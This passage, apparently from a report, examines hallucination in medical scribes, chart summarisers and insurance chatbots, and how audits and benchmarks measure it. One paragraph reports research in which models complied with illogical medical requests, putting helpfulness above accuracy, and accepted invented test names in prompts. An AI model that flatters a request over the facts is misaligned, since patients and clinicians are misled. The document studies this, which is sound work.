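As early as 2023, *AI chatbots not yet ready for clinical use* warned that gaps in a prompt made ChatGPT's hallucination worse while its wording stayed confident. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, recall that GPT-3 (2020) wrote fluent but invented prescriptions when clinical prompts were incomplete. Both examples involve models that are long out of date, but the 2026 audit of scribes found similar inventions in products now on sale.

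Unclear sound creates a similar gap one step earlier. Speech recognition software combines how well each possible word fits the sound with how likely that word is in context:

P(word | sound) ∝ P(sound | word) × P(word)

Suppose a patient mumbles "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine, and transcription software scores the sound at 0.6 for that word and 0.4 for "hydralazine", a blood-pressure drug (the figures are invented). If hydralazine is three times as likely in the context of the conversation, its score rises to 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 while hydroxyzine's stays at 0.6, and the software writes the wrong drug. If a cough covers the name completely, the software picks a word from context alone. The transcript may not mark the word as a guess, so the model that writes the note treats it as something the patient said.

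Some speech recognition software has also invented whole sentences. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions included harmful content such as violence or false claims about people. Inventions were more common when a recording had long stretches without speech, as recordings of people with aphasia often do. Whisper generates text token by token, much as a chatbot does, and during a silence it has little sound to constrain its output.

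Those tests used the 2023 version of Whisper. OpenAI has since added a setting that skips silent stretches where the transcript looks invented, and released newer speech models. The 1% figure therefore doesn't describe current scribes, many of which use other software. The mistakes that Healthwatch England and Fox and colleagues reported in 2026 were mostly wrong words, such as one drug name in place of another, which may be harder for a reader to notice than a sentence about violence.

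### Records that contradict each other

A long record can cause hallucination by containing too much. Suppose a chart from 2022 lists warfarin, which prevents blood clots. In 2024 a cardiologist replaces it with apixaban, a newer drug for the same purpose, but clinicians keep copying the old medication list into later notes. By 2026 the chart contains eleven mentions of warfarin and only one note that it was stopped.

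A model asked to list a patient's current medicines in one line could go wrong in two ways. It could write "warfarin", which matches most of the chart's entries but misses the one that overrides them. It could also write "warfarin and apixaban", a combination that could cause serious bleeding. Both drugs appear in the chart, but no entry records the patient taking both. A reviewer who searches the chart for each drug name will find them and could miss the hallucination.

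The output format makes this worse. A clinician who noticed the conflict could phone the patient or write "unclear whether warfarin has stopped", but a request for a short, definite list makes a model less likely to express that uncertainty. The same problem arises in a claims tool when a claimant gives one date for an accident and the hospital gives another.

Sometimes the answer isn't in the record, because only the patient knows which tablets she takes. Kalai and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover errors that depend on such hidden context, because it defines errors using only the question and the reply. The best the model can do in that case is report the conflict and leave the question to someone who can find the answer.

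### False details in the question

The user can also supply the false information. A patient may misremember the name of a test, or a policyholder may ask for the limit on cover that the policy doesn't include. The model then has to correct the mistake before it can answer, but models often fail to do this.

In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models elaborate on invented details in a prompt, which they counted as hallucination. They wrote 300 short clinical cases, had physicians check them, and planted one invented laboratory test, physical or X-ray sign, or disease in each. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". Six models processed the cases under three conditions, producing 5,400 outputs.

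With no added precautions, the hallucination rate ranged from 50% to 82% across the six models. A prompt designed to reduce hallucination lowered the average from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o, which did best, went from 53% to 23%.

The third condition removed chance from the choice of each token by setting the temperature to zero, so the models always chose the most likely one. This made no significant difference to the errors, so chance was not their main cause. When a question mentions a blood test, the most likely reply discusses the test as if it exists.

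Training models to be helpful probably also contributes to hallucination. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes research in which GPT-4 and similar models complied with illogical medical requests even though they had the information needed to identify the problem. Further training to correct this weakness improved their answers.

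In *New Model, Old Risks* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues gave GPT-5 cases with one invented detail each. Without a warning, it accepted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A single cautionary prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, so it could evidently treat most of the inventions as doubtful but usually didn't by default. Developers have replaced GPT-5 several times since, so neither GPT-5 figure is a safe guide to a product bought at the end of 2026.

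These rates come from questions that all contain a falsehood, so they are far higher than a chatbot's error rate on ordinary questions would be. For the same reason, the 300-case experiment could not show how often a model given the warning would reject a real but rare test. A patient with an uncommon disease might encounter that error more often than the one the warning prevents.

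## Hallucination rates and the standards behind them

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for researchers. Models and tasks differ, but much of the variation probably comes from how researchers count hallucinations.

Every hallucination rate depends on which errors are counted, what they are divided by, and the review standard, which is how strictly reviewers judge a suspected error. Suppose an AI scribe writes ten notes of 30 sentences each, and a reviewer suspects six sentences are hallucinations, three in one note and one each in three others. If all six count, 2% of the sentences are hallucinations and 40% of the notes contain one. If the reviewer accepts the three isolated sentences as reasonable inferences, the figures fall to 1% and 10%. Someone could honestly report any of these four figures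 as the scribe's hallucination rate.

### An audit of three AI scribes

The August 2026 audit by Fox and colleagues, the source of several examples in earlier sections, tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Fifty-seven were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, and 45 were simulated American visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 and planted traps in 30 of them. Two products received audio, while the third received transcripts and wrote two notes per consultation, bringing the total across all three to 565 notes. None of the products had access to a patient record.

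The researchers counted errors in two stages:

1. **Discovery.** Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times. Eleven passes each looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looked for anything else. The model proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check.
2. **Verification.** Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject a suspected error if rejecting it was at all defensible. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. About one in ten suspected errors survived, 618 in all.

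The surviving errors appeared in 177 notes (31.3%). The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance in which consultations were chosen, runs from 27.0% to 35.6%.

The 31.3% is the share of notes with a verified error of any kind, so it's higher than the hallucination rate would be. Of the 618 findings, 143 were omissions and 46 were misplaced text. Additions and wrong output, the classes that include most hallucinations, made up 63%. Several passes could find the same mistake, so the 618 findings include repeats and represent about 265 distinct errors by one grouping. Repeats don't affect the 31.3%, because each note counts once however many findings it has.

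The test conditions probably raised the rate. In one recording the patient's name was inaudible, and a note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. A scribe connected to the hospital's records would normally have the name. Excluding invented names and sexes lowers the share of notes with an error to 27.3%, and excluding invented dates as well lowers it to 24.8%. These are only rough estimates of a connected scribe's error rate, because access to records might not prevent all of these errors and could introduce others.

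The mix of consultations also affects the error rate. Verified errors appeared in 43.4% of the notes from the British recordings but in only 13.5% of those from the ten scripted consultations without planted traps. Across the three products, the share ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%. Fox and colleagues decline to rank them, partly because the product with the lowest rate was the only one given transcripts, so it did not have to recognise speech.

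Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the models had accepted. One, a physician and an author of the audit, upheld 20 of 21 verified errors. The other, who had no involvement in the study, upheld 12 of 12. The samples also included 13 suspected errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine.

That last result suggests the strict procedure misses real errors, but it could also mean that clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker shows them, since the two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. The check can't distinguish between these explanations.

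Fox and colleagues carried out the audit at Composo and declare that they build evaluation tools commercially, so they stand to gain if buyers worry about measurement. They used none of their commercial products in the count. They published the prompts, the models' verdicts and the supporting transcript passages, which lets others repeat the procedure. They withheld the notes and the names of the audited products, so nobody else can check the figures for each product.

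### How the review instruction changes the rate

In the audit's most useful experiment, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rejudge 1,295 suspected errors from 115 of the notes under a different instruction. They had originally told the model to reject a suspected error if it could defend doing so. This time they told it to accept the error if a reasonable reviewer would want a correction before the note entered the record, even a minor or arguable one. The model, notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

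The share of suspected errors that the model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The table labels the original instruction "strict" because it requires strong proof of an error. The "lenient" instruction requires less proof, so more suspected errors count against the scribe.

| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors accepted | Notes with at least one accepted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
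| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models plus the tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Under the lenient instruction, the model accepted every error that the full strict panel had accepted and 889 more, so the two standards agree on the clearest errors but differ on how much else to include. The choice of model also had a large effect. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Adding a second model and a tiebreak to Claude Opus 5 changed the share accepted by only one percentage point. Knowing which instruction a vendor's models followed is therefore much more informative than knowing that two models checked every note.

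The instruction also affects which kinds of error seem common. In the full audit, the strict panel accepted 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and values, 24.6% of suspected inventions and 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript but has to judge whether a missing detail belonged in the note. This helps explain why omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this audit, compared with between 54% and 86% in earlier audits that used human reviewers.

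A precise definition of hallucination doesn't remove the problem, because reviewers who agree that it means a statement without support can still disagree over how much support a particular sentence needs. In the sample, the lenient reviewer accepted at least 63% of suspected errors in every category with enough cases to measure, including inventions.

Other researchers have found similar effects. As described earlier, in Augnito's *Beyond Literal Summarization*, the hallucination rate measured by a model judge fell by about three-quarters when reasonable inference was allowed. Fox and colleagues also cite two 2026 preprints by Bergman and colleagues. In the first, from a scribe vendor, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while clinicians working without its help found them in 6.2% of the same notes. In the second, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors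 were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Human reviewers can also be very literal. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* describes a call in which one doctor told another that a patient had cirrhosis and an altered mental state. The model's summary added hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that liver disease can cause. The raters labelled this a hallucination because nobody had said it, although they did not report such inferences as inaccurate. Under Augnito's more permissive scheme, it might have passed as a reasonable inference.

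Fox and colleagues conclude that neither of their standards gives the true rate. That is fair for a count of all errors, but each standard has its uses. The strict instruction suits a hospital that wants a vendor to fix clear failures, because the vendor can't easily dispute the findings. The lenient one is more useful for estimating how much correction doctors will have to do. A comparison of products must at least apply the same standard to each, and even then the ranking can depend on which standard is used. Under the lenient instruction, the gap between the three scribes almost closed, and the two that listened to audio swapped ranks.

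According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England requires organisations that adopt an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but sets no standard for calculating it. They give the example of a vendor that advertised capturing 90.2% of relevant details. The vendor counted a missing detail as a defect only if the detail was major or critical, which nobody could tell from the percentage.

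### From sentences to notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. In their study, 1.47% of the sentences in clinical notes were hallucinations, and the notes left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which sells an AI scribe. They tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but people still quote the 1.47%.

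The researchers ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, changing the prompt or the procedure between experiments. This produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript and marked it as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers found 191 hallucinated sentences, 84 of which could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

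To compare this with a rate per note, start with the average length, which is 12,999 ÷ 450, or about 28.9 sentences. If each sentence has probability p of being a hallucination, and one hallucination makes another no more or less likely, then the probability that a note of n sentences contains at least one is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0147 and n = 28.9, the result is about 35%, so even a rate of 1.47% per sentence would affect roughly one note in three.

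The true figure was probably lower because hallucinations tend to cluster. If a model gets a patient's drug wrong, it may repeat the mistake in the history, the medication list and the plan, producing three hallucinated sentences but only one affected note. In the extreme case where all 191 sentences came in groups of three, they could affect at most 64 of the 450 notes, or 14%.

Hallucinations also clustered by experiment. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. The 25 notes from this experiment contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. Another experiment, with a different prompt, produced three. Treating the experiment with 54 hallucinations separately from the others, but still assuming independence within each group, lowers the estimated share of notes with at least one hallucination from 35%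 to about 31%. Clustering within notes would lower it further.

The 1.47% figure is an average over experiments with very different results, including prompts that worked well and prompts that the company would never have released, so it was not the error rate of any one product. It also appears to include 25 notes written by clinicians, because one of the 18 experiments tested those instead of the model's notes.

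The estimate of 31% is almost the same as Fox and colleagues' 31.3%, but this is a coincidence. The 31% covers hallucinations of any importance, while the 31.3% includes omissions and leaves out errors that seemed minor. Asgari and colleagues took most of their consultations from a set of British recordings that Fox and colleagues also used in their later audit, which found errors in 43.4% of the notes from those recordings. The rates of 1.47% and 31.3% are therefore much closer than they look, but these comparisons don't show whether scribes improved or got worse between 2023 and 2026.

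The omission rate needs a similar conversion, because its denominator is the number of sentences in the transcript. Transcripts averaged 110 sentences, so a rate of 3.45% means that the average note left out 3.8 relevant sentences, compared with 0.42 hallucinated sentences. Omissions were therefore nine times as common as hallucinations by count, although the omission percentage was only a little over twice the hallucination percentage. Hallucinations were more likely to be serious (44%, against 17% of omissions), but the notes still had more than three times as many serious omissions as serious hallucinations.

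### Counting vendors instead of notes

The Auditor General of Ontario's special report of May 2026 used a different denominator, the number of vendors tested. In the two-recording test described earlier, nine of the 20 vendors' scribes hallucinated and 12 recorded the wrong drug.

Nine of the 20 vendors (45%) submitted at least one note that contained a hallucination. If each vendor submitted two notes, between nine and 18 of the 40 notes contained a hallucination, or 22.5% to 45%.

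The share of vendors with at least one hallucination also depends on the number of recordings in the test. If every scribe hallucinated in 26% of its notes, about 45% of vendors would show at least one hallucination in a test with two recordings, and about 95% would in a test with ten. The audit's figures for missing information show the same effect. Notes from 17 vendors (85%) missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one recording, but only six vendors' notes (30%) did so in both.

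Some features of the test could have made the scribes look better than they were. The vendors generated the notes themselves, offline, and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditor pointed out that a vendor could still have processed the recordings several times and submitted its best attempt. Accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points in the purchasing evaluation and had no minimum score, so a vendor could win approval with a zero for accuracy.

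Several people in Canadian healthcare objected to the audit. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the consultant Will Falk argued that the audit described products from 2024 and that newer ones are better. He added that every serious user expects clinicians to review the notes. Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped develop a scribe in Alberta, made the same two points to Glauser.

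These figures are too old to use for choosing a scribe at the end of 2026. The 2026 audit by Fox and colleagues found that products in current use still made the same kinds of mistake, including wrong drugs and findings from examinations that never happened. But the two audits used different recordings and review standards, so comparing them can't show how much scribes have improved.

Ontario's evaluators measured errors in draft notes, but patients are affected by the errors that remain after a doctor has signed the note. How many remain depends on how often doctors catch them during review, which the test did not measure. Supply Ontario, the agency that ran the purchase, agreed with four of the five recommendations addressed to it and partly agreed with the fifth.

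### Summaries of patient records

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, evaluated an Epic tool that summarises hospital patients' charts. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the results from their preprint. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 small factual claims and flagged 11.79% of the claims as hallucinations.

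The average summary contained 60 claims, about seven of which were flagged. If hallucinations were independent, almost every summary would contain at least one, but the headline could leave readers thinking that about one summary in eight does.

The figure also depends on the detector. The researchers developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five others, which contained 295 claims. It agreed with physicians on 96.95% of them, or all but nine. But because most claims in a summary are correct, even a poor detector can agree with physicians most of the time. If 12% of claims were hallucinations, a detector that never flagged anything would agree with physicians 88% of the time.

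If nine disagreements in 295 is typical, physicians checking all the summaries would have found a rate between about 9% and 15%, depending on whether the detector flags too much or too little. Five summaries are too few to be very confident in even that range.

On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient, so it may have left out important information, which a hallucination rate would not capture. When the tool generated 385 summaries a second time, only 37.9% had the same meaning as the first version. Two doctors who open the same chart could therefore see different claims, and a hallucination might appear in only one of their summaries.

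In the San Francisco study of emergency visits described earlier, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues used the whole summary as the unit of measurement and found hallucinations in 42% of those written by GPT-4. They drew their 100 visits at random from about 202,000, which is a strength because many tests use a few simulated conversations. Hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the plan, the section that sets out what should happen next. GPT-4 produced about three times as many error-free summaries as the older GPT-3.5-turbo, but both models are now long out of date.

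The 42% rate for GPT-4 and the 12% rate for the tool at Mount Sinai do not show whether hallucination has fallen. The first is the share of summaries with a hallucination, and the second is a share of individual claims. Measured by summary, the newer tool's rate is nearly 100%, but that figure is not comparable with GPT-4's either. The San Francisco summaries each covered a single emergency visit, while those at Mount Sinai drew on much larger charts and made dozens of claims. Human reviewers judged the first set and software judged the second.

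### A rate of zero for insurance letters

*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) reports no confirmed clinical hallucinations in 135 letters asking insurers to approve treatment. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the letters from prepared patient scenarios. The researchers looked for invented drugs, clinical trials, test results and insurer policies, and for wrong diagnosis codes. However, they manually reviewed only five letters in detail.

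A count of zero still leaves room for a substantial error rate. If reviewers find no hallucinations in n randomly chosen letters, the highest rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives 2.2% for 135 thoroughly checked letters and 45% for five. Here, five letters were checked thoroughly and the other 130 more lightly, so the figure lies somewhere between the two, depending on how much the lighter check would have caught.

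The letters were also an easy test because each prompt supplied the facts the model needed. The researchers acknowledge that a tool working from incomplete records might fill the gaps from its training and hallucinate more. The check compared each letter with its scenario, so it measured faithfulness. The authorization request in the earlier migraine example would have passed such a check because it faithfully repeated the false line in the chart.

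### How human-written notes compare

Doctors also write things in their notes that the consultation does not support. A hospital deciding whether to adopt an AI scribe needs to know how the scribe's error rate compares with its doctors' own, and the only fair way to find out is to review both by the same standard. Fox and colleagues included no human-written notes in their audit, so it can't be used for this comparison.

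In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) compared notes from Suki AI's scribe with notes written by physicians. Several of the researchers worked at Suki AI. For each of 97 real visits recorded in October 2024, the scribe wrote one note, and a physician who had not been present wrote another from the same recording and transcript. Two clinicians in the relevant specialty then reviewed both notes without knowing which was which.

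The reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI-written notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). They rated the AI notes more thorough but less succinct. Overall, they preferred the AI's note 47% of the time and the physician's 39%.

The review standard was a single yes-or-no question about whether any inaccuracies came from hallucinated content. Fox and colleagues object that, because this standard flagged a fifth of physicians' notes, the results reflect the standard as much as the product. That is a good reason to distrust both percentages as absolute rates. The gap between them is more reliable, because the same reviewers applied the same question to both sets of notes without knowing who had written them. The gap also counts against the vendor's own product, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain it.

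The gap may not carry over to an ordinary clinic, though. The physicians who wrote the comparison notes worked from a recording and a transcript, while a doctor writing from memory at the end of the day may make more mistakes. Only one physician wrote the notes for each specialty, so one careful or careless writer could shift the result. The researchers also excluded visits with any information that could identify the patient, which left 126 of the 930 they had screened.

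Other comparisons gave different results. In one experiment by Asgari and colleagues, clinicians wrote notes from transcripts, and reviewers found slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions in these notes than in the model's. The review standard may explain part of the difference in hallucinations, because clinicians often write down what they infer, and these reviewers counted any sentence without evidence in the transcript as a hallucination.

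In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, raters identified 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. They labelled only one of the AI's errors a hallucination. The AI had written that a doctor raised a patient's dose of diabetes medication because the disease was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor raised it because the patient was tolerating the lower dose, and the test that would show any worsening had not been done. The drug and the dose change were correct, so a reviewer who checked only those facts would have missed the invented reason.

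Results for hospital summaries are less favourable to AI. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared AI and physician summaries of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. Reviewers rated them similar in quality, but the AI summaries contained more errors. On a scale from 0 to 7, the average potential for harm was low for both, at 0.84 for the AI summaries and 0.36 for the physicians'.

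Doctors at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, tested an AI summary tool on 100 admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that junior doctors changed less of the AI's drafts than of physicians' drafts. Senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the summaries that began as AI drafts. They compared the summaries after a doctor had edited them, and edited summaries are closer to what enters the record than the unedited drafts used in most audits.

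Studies in which doctors judge their own AI scribe's notes raise another difficulty. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians assessed 356 of the 7,545 notes that a scribe had helped them write in the summer of 2024. Fox and colleagues report that these physicians found accidental omissions in 18% of the notes, close to the 15.4% that Fox's team found in its own audit.

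The physicians had been in the room, so they could recognise details that a recording might miss. But they were checking the notes against memory, and a doctor who has forgotten something the patient said won't notice that the scribe left it out.

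## Test sets for medicine and insurance

A test set, or benchmark, makes models easier to compare because every model gets the same items and is graded in the same way. But scores on many medical and insurance tests also depend on knowledge, judgment or thoroughness, so a model can improve its score without hallucinating less.

### Questions with planted falsehoods

One way to test for hallucination is to give a model a false statement and check whether it rejects it. Med-HALT, a test from 2023, did this with medical exam questions. The model had to assess a randomly chosen answer that the prompt presented as correct. In an invented example, the prompt might give insulin as the treatment for an underactive thyroid, and a model that hallucinates would explain how insulin restores thyroid function. Other parts used nonsensical questions or required models to recall details of published papers.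 The published scores come from 2023 models and are now only of historical interest.

In MedHallu (2025), the model checks an answer instead of writing one. Each item pairs a question about medical research with an answer, and the model has to decide whether the answer is true or false. In an invented example, a study found that a drug made no difference to the length of hospital stays, but the false answer claims that it shortened them by two days. *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 repeatedly refined MedHallu's false answers to make them harder to spot.

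Both tests target hallucination more directly than an ordinary medical exam does, although a model also needs medical knowledge to recognise a false answer. A good MedHallu score shows that a model can detect false statements written by others, but the model may still make up its own. Omar and colleagues' cases with invented laboratory tests, described earlier, are closer to a chatbot's work because the model has to write a reply.

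### Rubrics written by physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Hard* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries were involved. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good reply should and shouldn't contain, and a model judge checks the reply against it. In an invented example, a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C. The rubric might award points for telling the parent to get medical help at once and deduct points for suggesting a dose of ibuprofen.

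OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists the qualities that the rubrics assess, including accuracy, safety, communication, completeness and sending people to a doctor when necessary. Only some of these concern hallucination, so HealthBench mainly tests whether a model gives good medical advice. An invented statistic may not change a reply's score if no rubric item covers it, and a reply with no false statements can still score badly because it leaves out useful advice.

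A newer version, HealthBench Professional, covers questions from clinicians. According to the abstract of its paper, as reposted by Wizwand, the developers selected the items from 15,079 candidates and deliberately included more of those that were difficult for recent OpenAI models. In about a third of the items, physicians were trying to make the model fail. A version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians outscored physicians who answered the questions with unlimited time and web access.

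OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the following scores out of 100, adjusted for the length of the replies:

| Version | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on, is close to its ceiling and no longer separates these models. OpenAI believes that the main HealthBench is also approaching a "noise ceiling", where differences in score come mostly from chance and inconsistent grading. This ceiling can be well below 100, for example if physicians disagree about what a good reply contains. OpenAI recommends the Professional version for measuring further progress. LLM Stats lists a higher HealthBench Hard score of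 42.8 for Meta's Muse Spark, but the two scores are comparable only if Meta adjusted for length in the same way.

The length adjustment matters because a longer reply has more chances to satisfy the rubric. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5's replies averaged 3,818 characters, and the deduction lowered its score from 57.2 to 51.8. Without the deduction, developers would have a reason to make replies longer, even though each added sentence could contain a hallucination.

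### Summaries and patient records

Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, developed the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which estimates whether a summary is consistent with its source. For Vectara's public leaderboard, each language model summarises the same short documents. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that HHEM classifies as inconsistent with their documents.

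In a hypothetical example, an article reports that a factory fire injured two workers. A summary that says the fire killed them should fail, but one that mentions only the fire should pass, even though it leaves out the injuries. The test measures faithfulness almost exclusively, because the model needs little knowledge beyond the article.

Med-HEAL builds on EHRNoteQA, a set of 962 questions about real patients' hospital discharge summaries, with reference answers that clinicians verified. One question asks for a patient's final diagnosis. A model answered "pneumonia", which the doctors first suspected, but by discharge they had confirmed heart failure. Both conditions appear in the record, so the model has to work out which one the doctors confirmed.

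Liao and colleagues built the Med-HEAL collection from the 348 wrong answers given by BioMistral-7B, a small medical model. The model answered 63.8% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy was 74.1% when it had to read one discharge summary and 38.9% when it had to read three.

Many of the answers that Med-HEAL presents as hallucinations would not meet the definition used here. Its error types include leaving two drugs out of a medication list and answering that a patient's potassium was "low" when the record gives 3.1. GPT-4o labelled 82.2% of the wrong answers as incomplete reasoning and 5.2% as citing made-up sources, with many answers in more than one class. Med-HEAL therefore tests how well a model can read a record, and hallucination is only one of the errors it counts. Liao and colleagues tested small open models, so the scores don't show how well current leading models would do.

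### Harm ratings of clinical advice

NOHARM measures how much harm a model's advice could do if a doctor followed it exactly. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes how researchers adapted 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. They also wrote ten variants of each case with extra details that should not affect the answer, for a total of 1,100 items.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wants her next dose. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the automated grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction. The researchers use this response as their example of a weaker answer.

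To create the scoring key, three physicians rated every plausible action in each case, 4,249 in all, on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 means that carrying it out could. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. The main score combines precision (P), the share of the model's recommendations that were appropriate, with recall (R), the share of appropriate actions that it recommended:

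F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In both shares, actions are weighted by their potential for harm, at 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. If 90% of a model's advice is appropriate but the advice covers half of what the patient needs, the model's score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.4, or about 0.64.

On NOHARM, 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval grounding gave advice with potential for severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have carried that risk in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and the rest were harmful recommendations. NOHARM is a good test of safety but a poor measure of hallucination, because advice can be harmful through bad judgment without any invented fact, as when a system advises the woman with melanoma to have another infusion.

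The clinical tools did better than the general-purpose models. Doximity has publicised its result in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026), which reports that its tool outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The best systems have little room left to improve on severe harm, because 2.9% is about three of the 100 original cases. Small differences between them could easily be due to chance.

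### Tests for insurance

The two largest insurance tests described here come from Chinese researchers. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *InsQABench*, wrote test questions of three kinds:

- **General knowledge (990 questions).** One asks, "What is Payment Coordination?", meaning the rules for when more than one policy covers the same cost. This kind tests knowledge.
- **Database questions (546).** The model has to write queries to find facts about companies and products among 25,620 records. It can fail because a customer used a company's short name and the database has the full one.
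- **Policy clauses (870).** The model answers from insurance documents, which average about five pages and run to 66. This is the closest of the three to a policy chatbot's work and the best test of faithfulness.

Each question has a reference answer to compare with the model's. The reference answers may contain errors. The name of one source for the general questions, BX_GPT_3.5, suggests that an early language model wrote some of the material.

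INSEva is much larger, with 39,166 items from sources such as professional exams and regulations. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) published it in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*, along with INS-S1, an insurance model they built at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Questions with a single right answer are scored for accuracy. For open questions, a language model checks whether the answer is faithful to the material supplied.

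Only the open questions measure hallucination even somewhat directly. On an exam question, a model may choose the wrong option because it doesn't know a rule or has miscalculated a premium. One model scored 54.25 in the actuarial part but 86.47 in another area, so the total score combines very different abilities.

The larger version of INS-S1 scored 90.14 overall on INSEva, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (84.23), DeepSeek-R1 (82.47) and GPT-4o (79.41). Newer models have since replaced all three competitors, so the scores show little about the models an insurer could buy at the end of 2026. A score of 90 suggests that INSEva may soon be too easy to distinguish the best models, although INS-S1 had an advantage because the test's own developers built it.

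Public tests on English-language policies and claims are scarce, probably because claim files contain private medical information and insurers have little reason to publish them. The most useful recent one is the Medical Long Context Reasoning benchmark (MLCR) from Wisedocs, which sells software for reviewing claims. Wisedocs' *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* gives the example of a claims professional reconstructing a patient's history from a record of 150 visits. Wisedocs wrote synthetic medical cases of 25,000 to 64,000 tokens, with questions at six levels of difficulty, the easiest of which require finding a single fact.

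Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* gives results for current models on the hard questions. To pass, an answer must be complete and contain no claim that contradicts the record. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 41.7% each. On this test, leading models seldom contradict the record but often leave out something important. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.9% for accuracy, but no model scored above 64.8% for completeness.

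The accuracy score may still miss extrinsic hallucinations, such as an invented physiotherapy referral, because they don't contradict the record. Synthetic records may also be tidier than real ones. Wisedocs benefits commercially from evidence that general-purpose models struggle with claims.

kaydotai's *LongListBench* tests a narrower task, which is assembling complete lists of records from long insurance documents. It includes three commercial policy packets in which the relevant details are far apart. Neither test covers the most common use of a policy chatbot, where a customer asks in ordinary English whether their own policy covers something.

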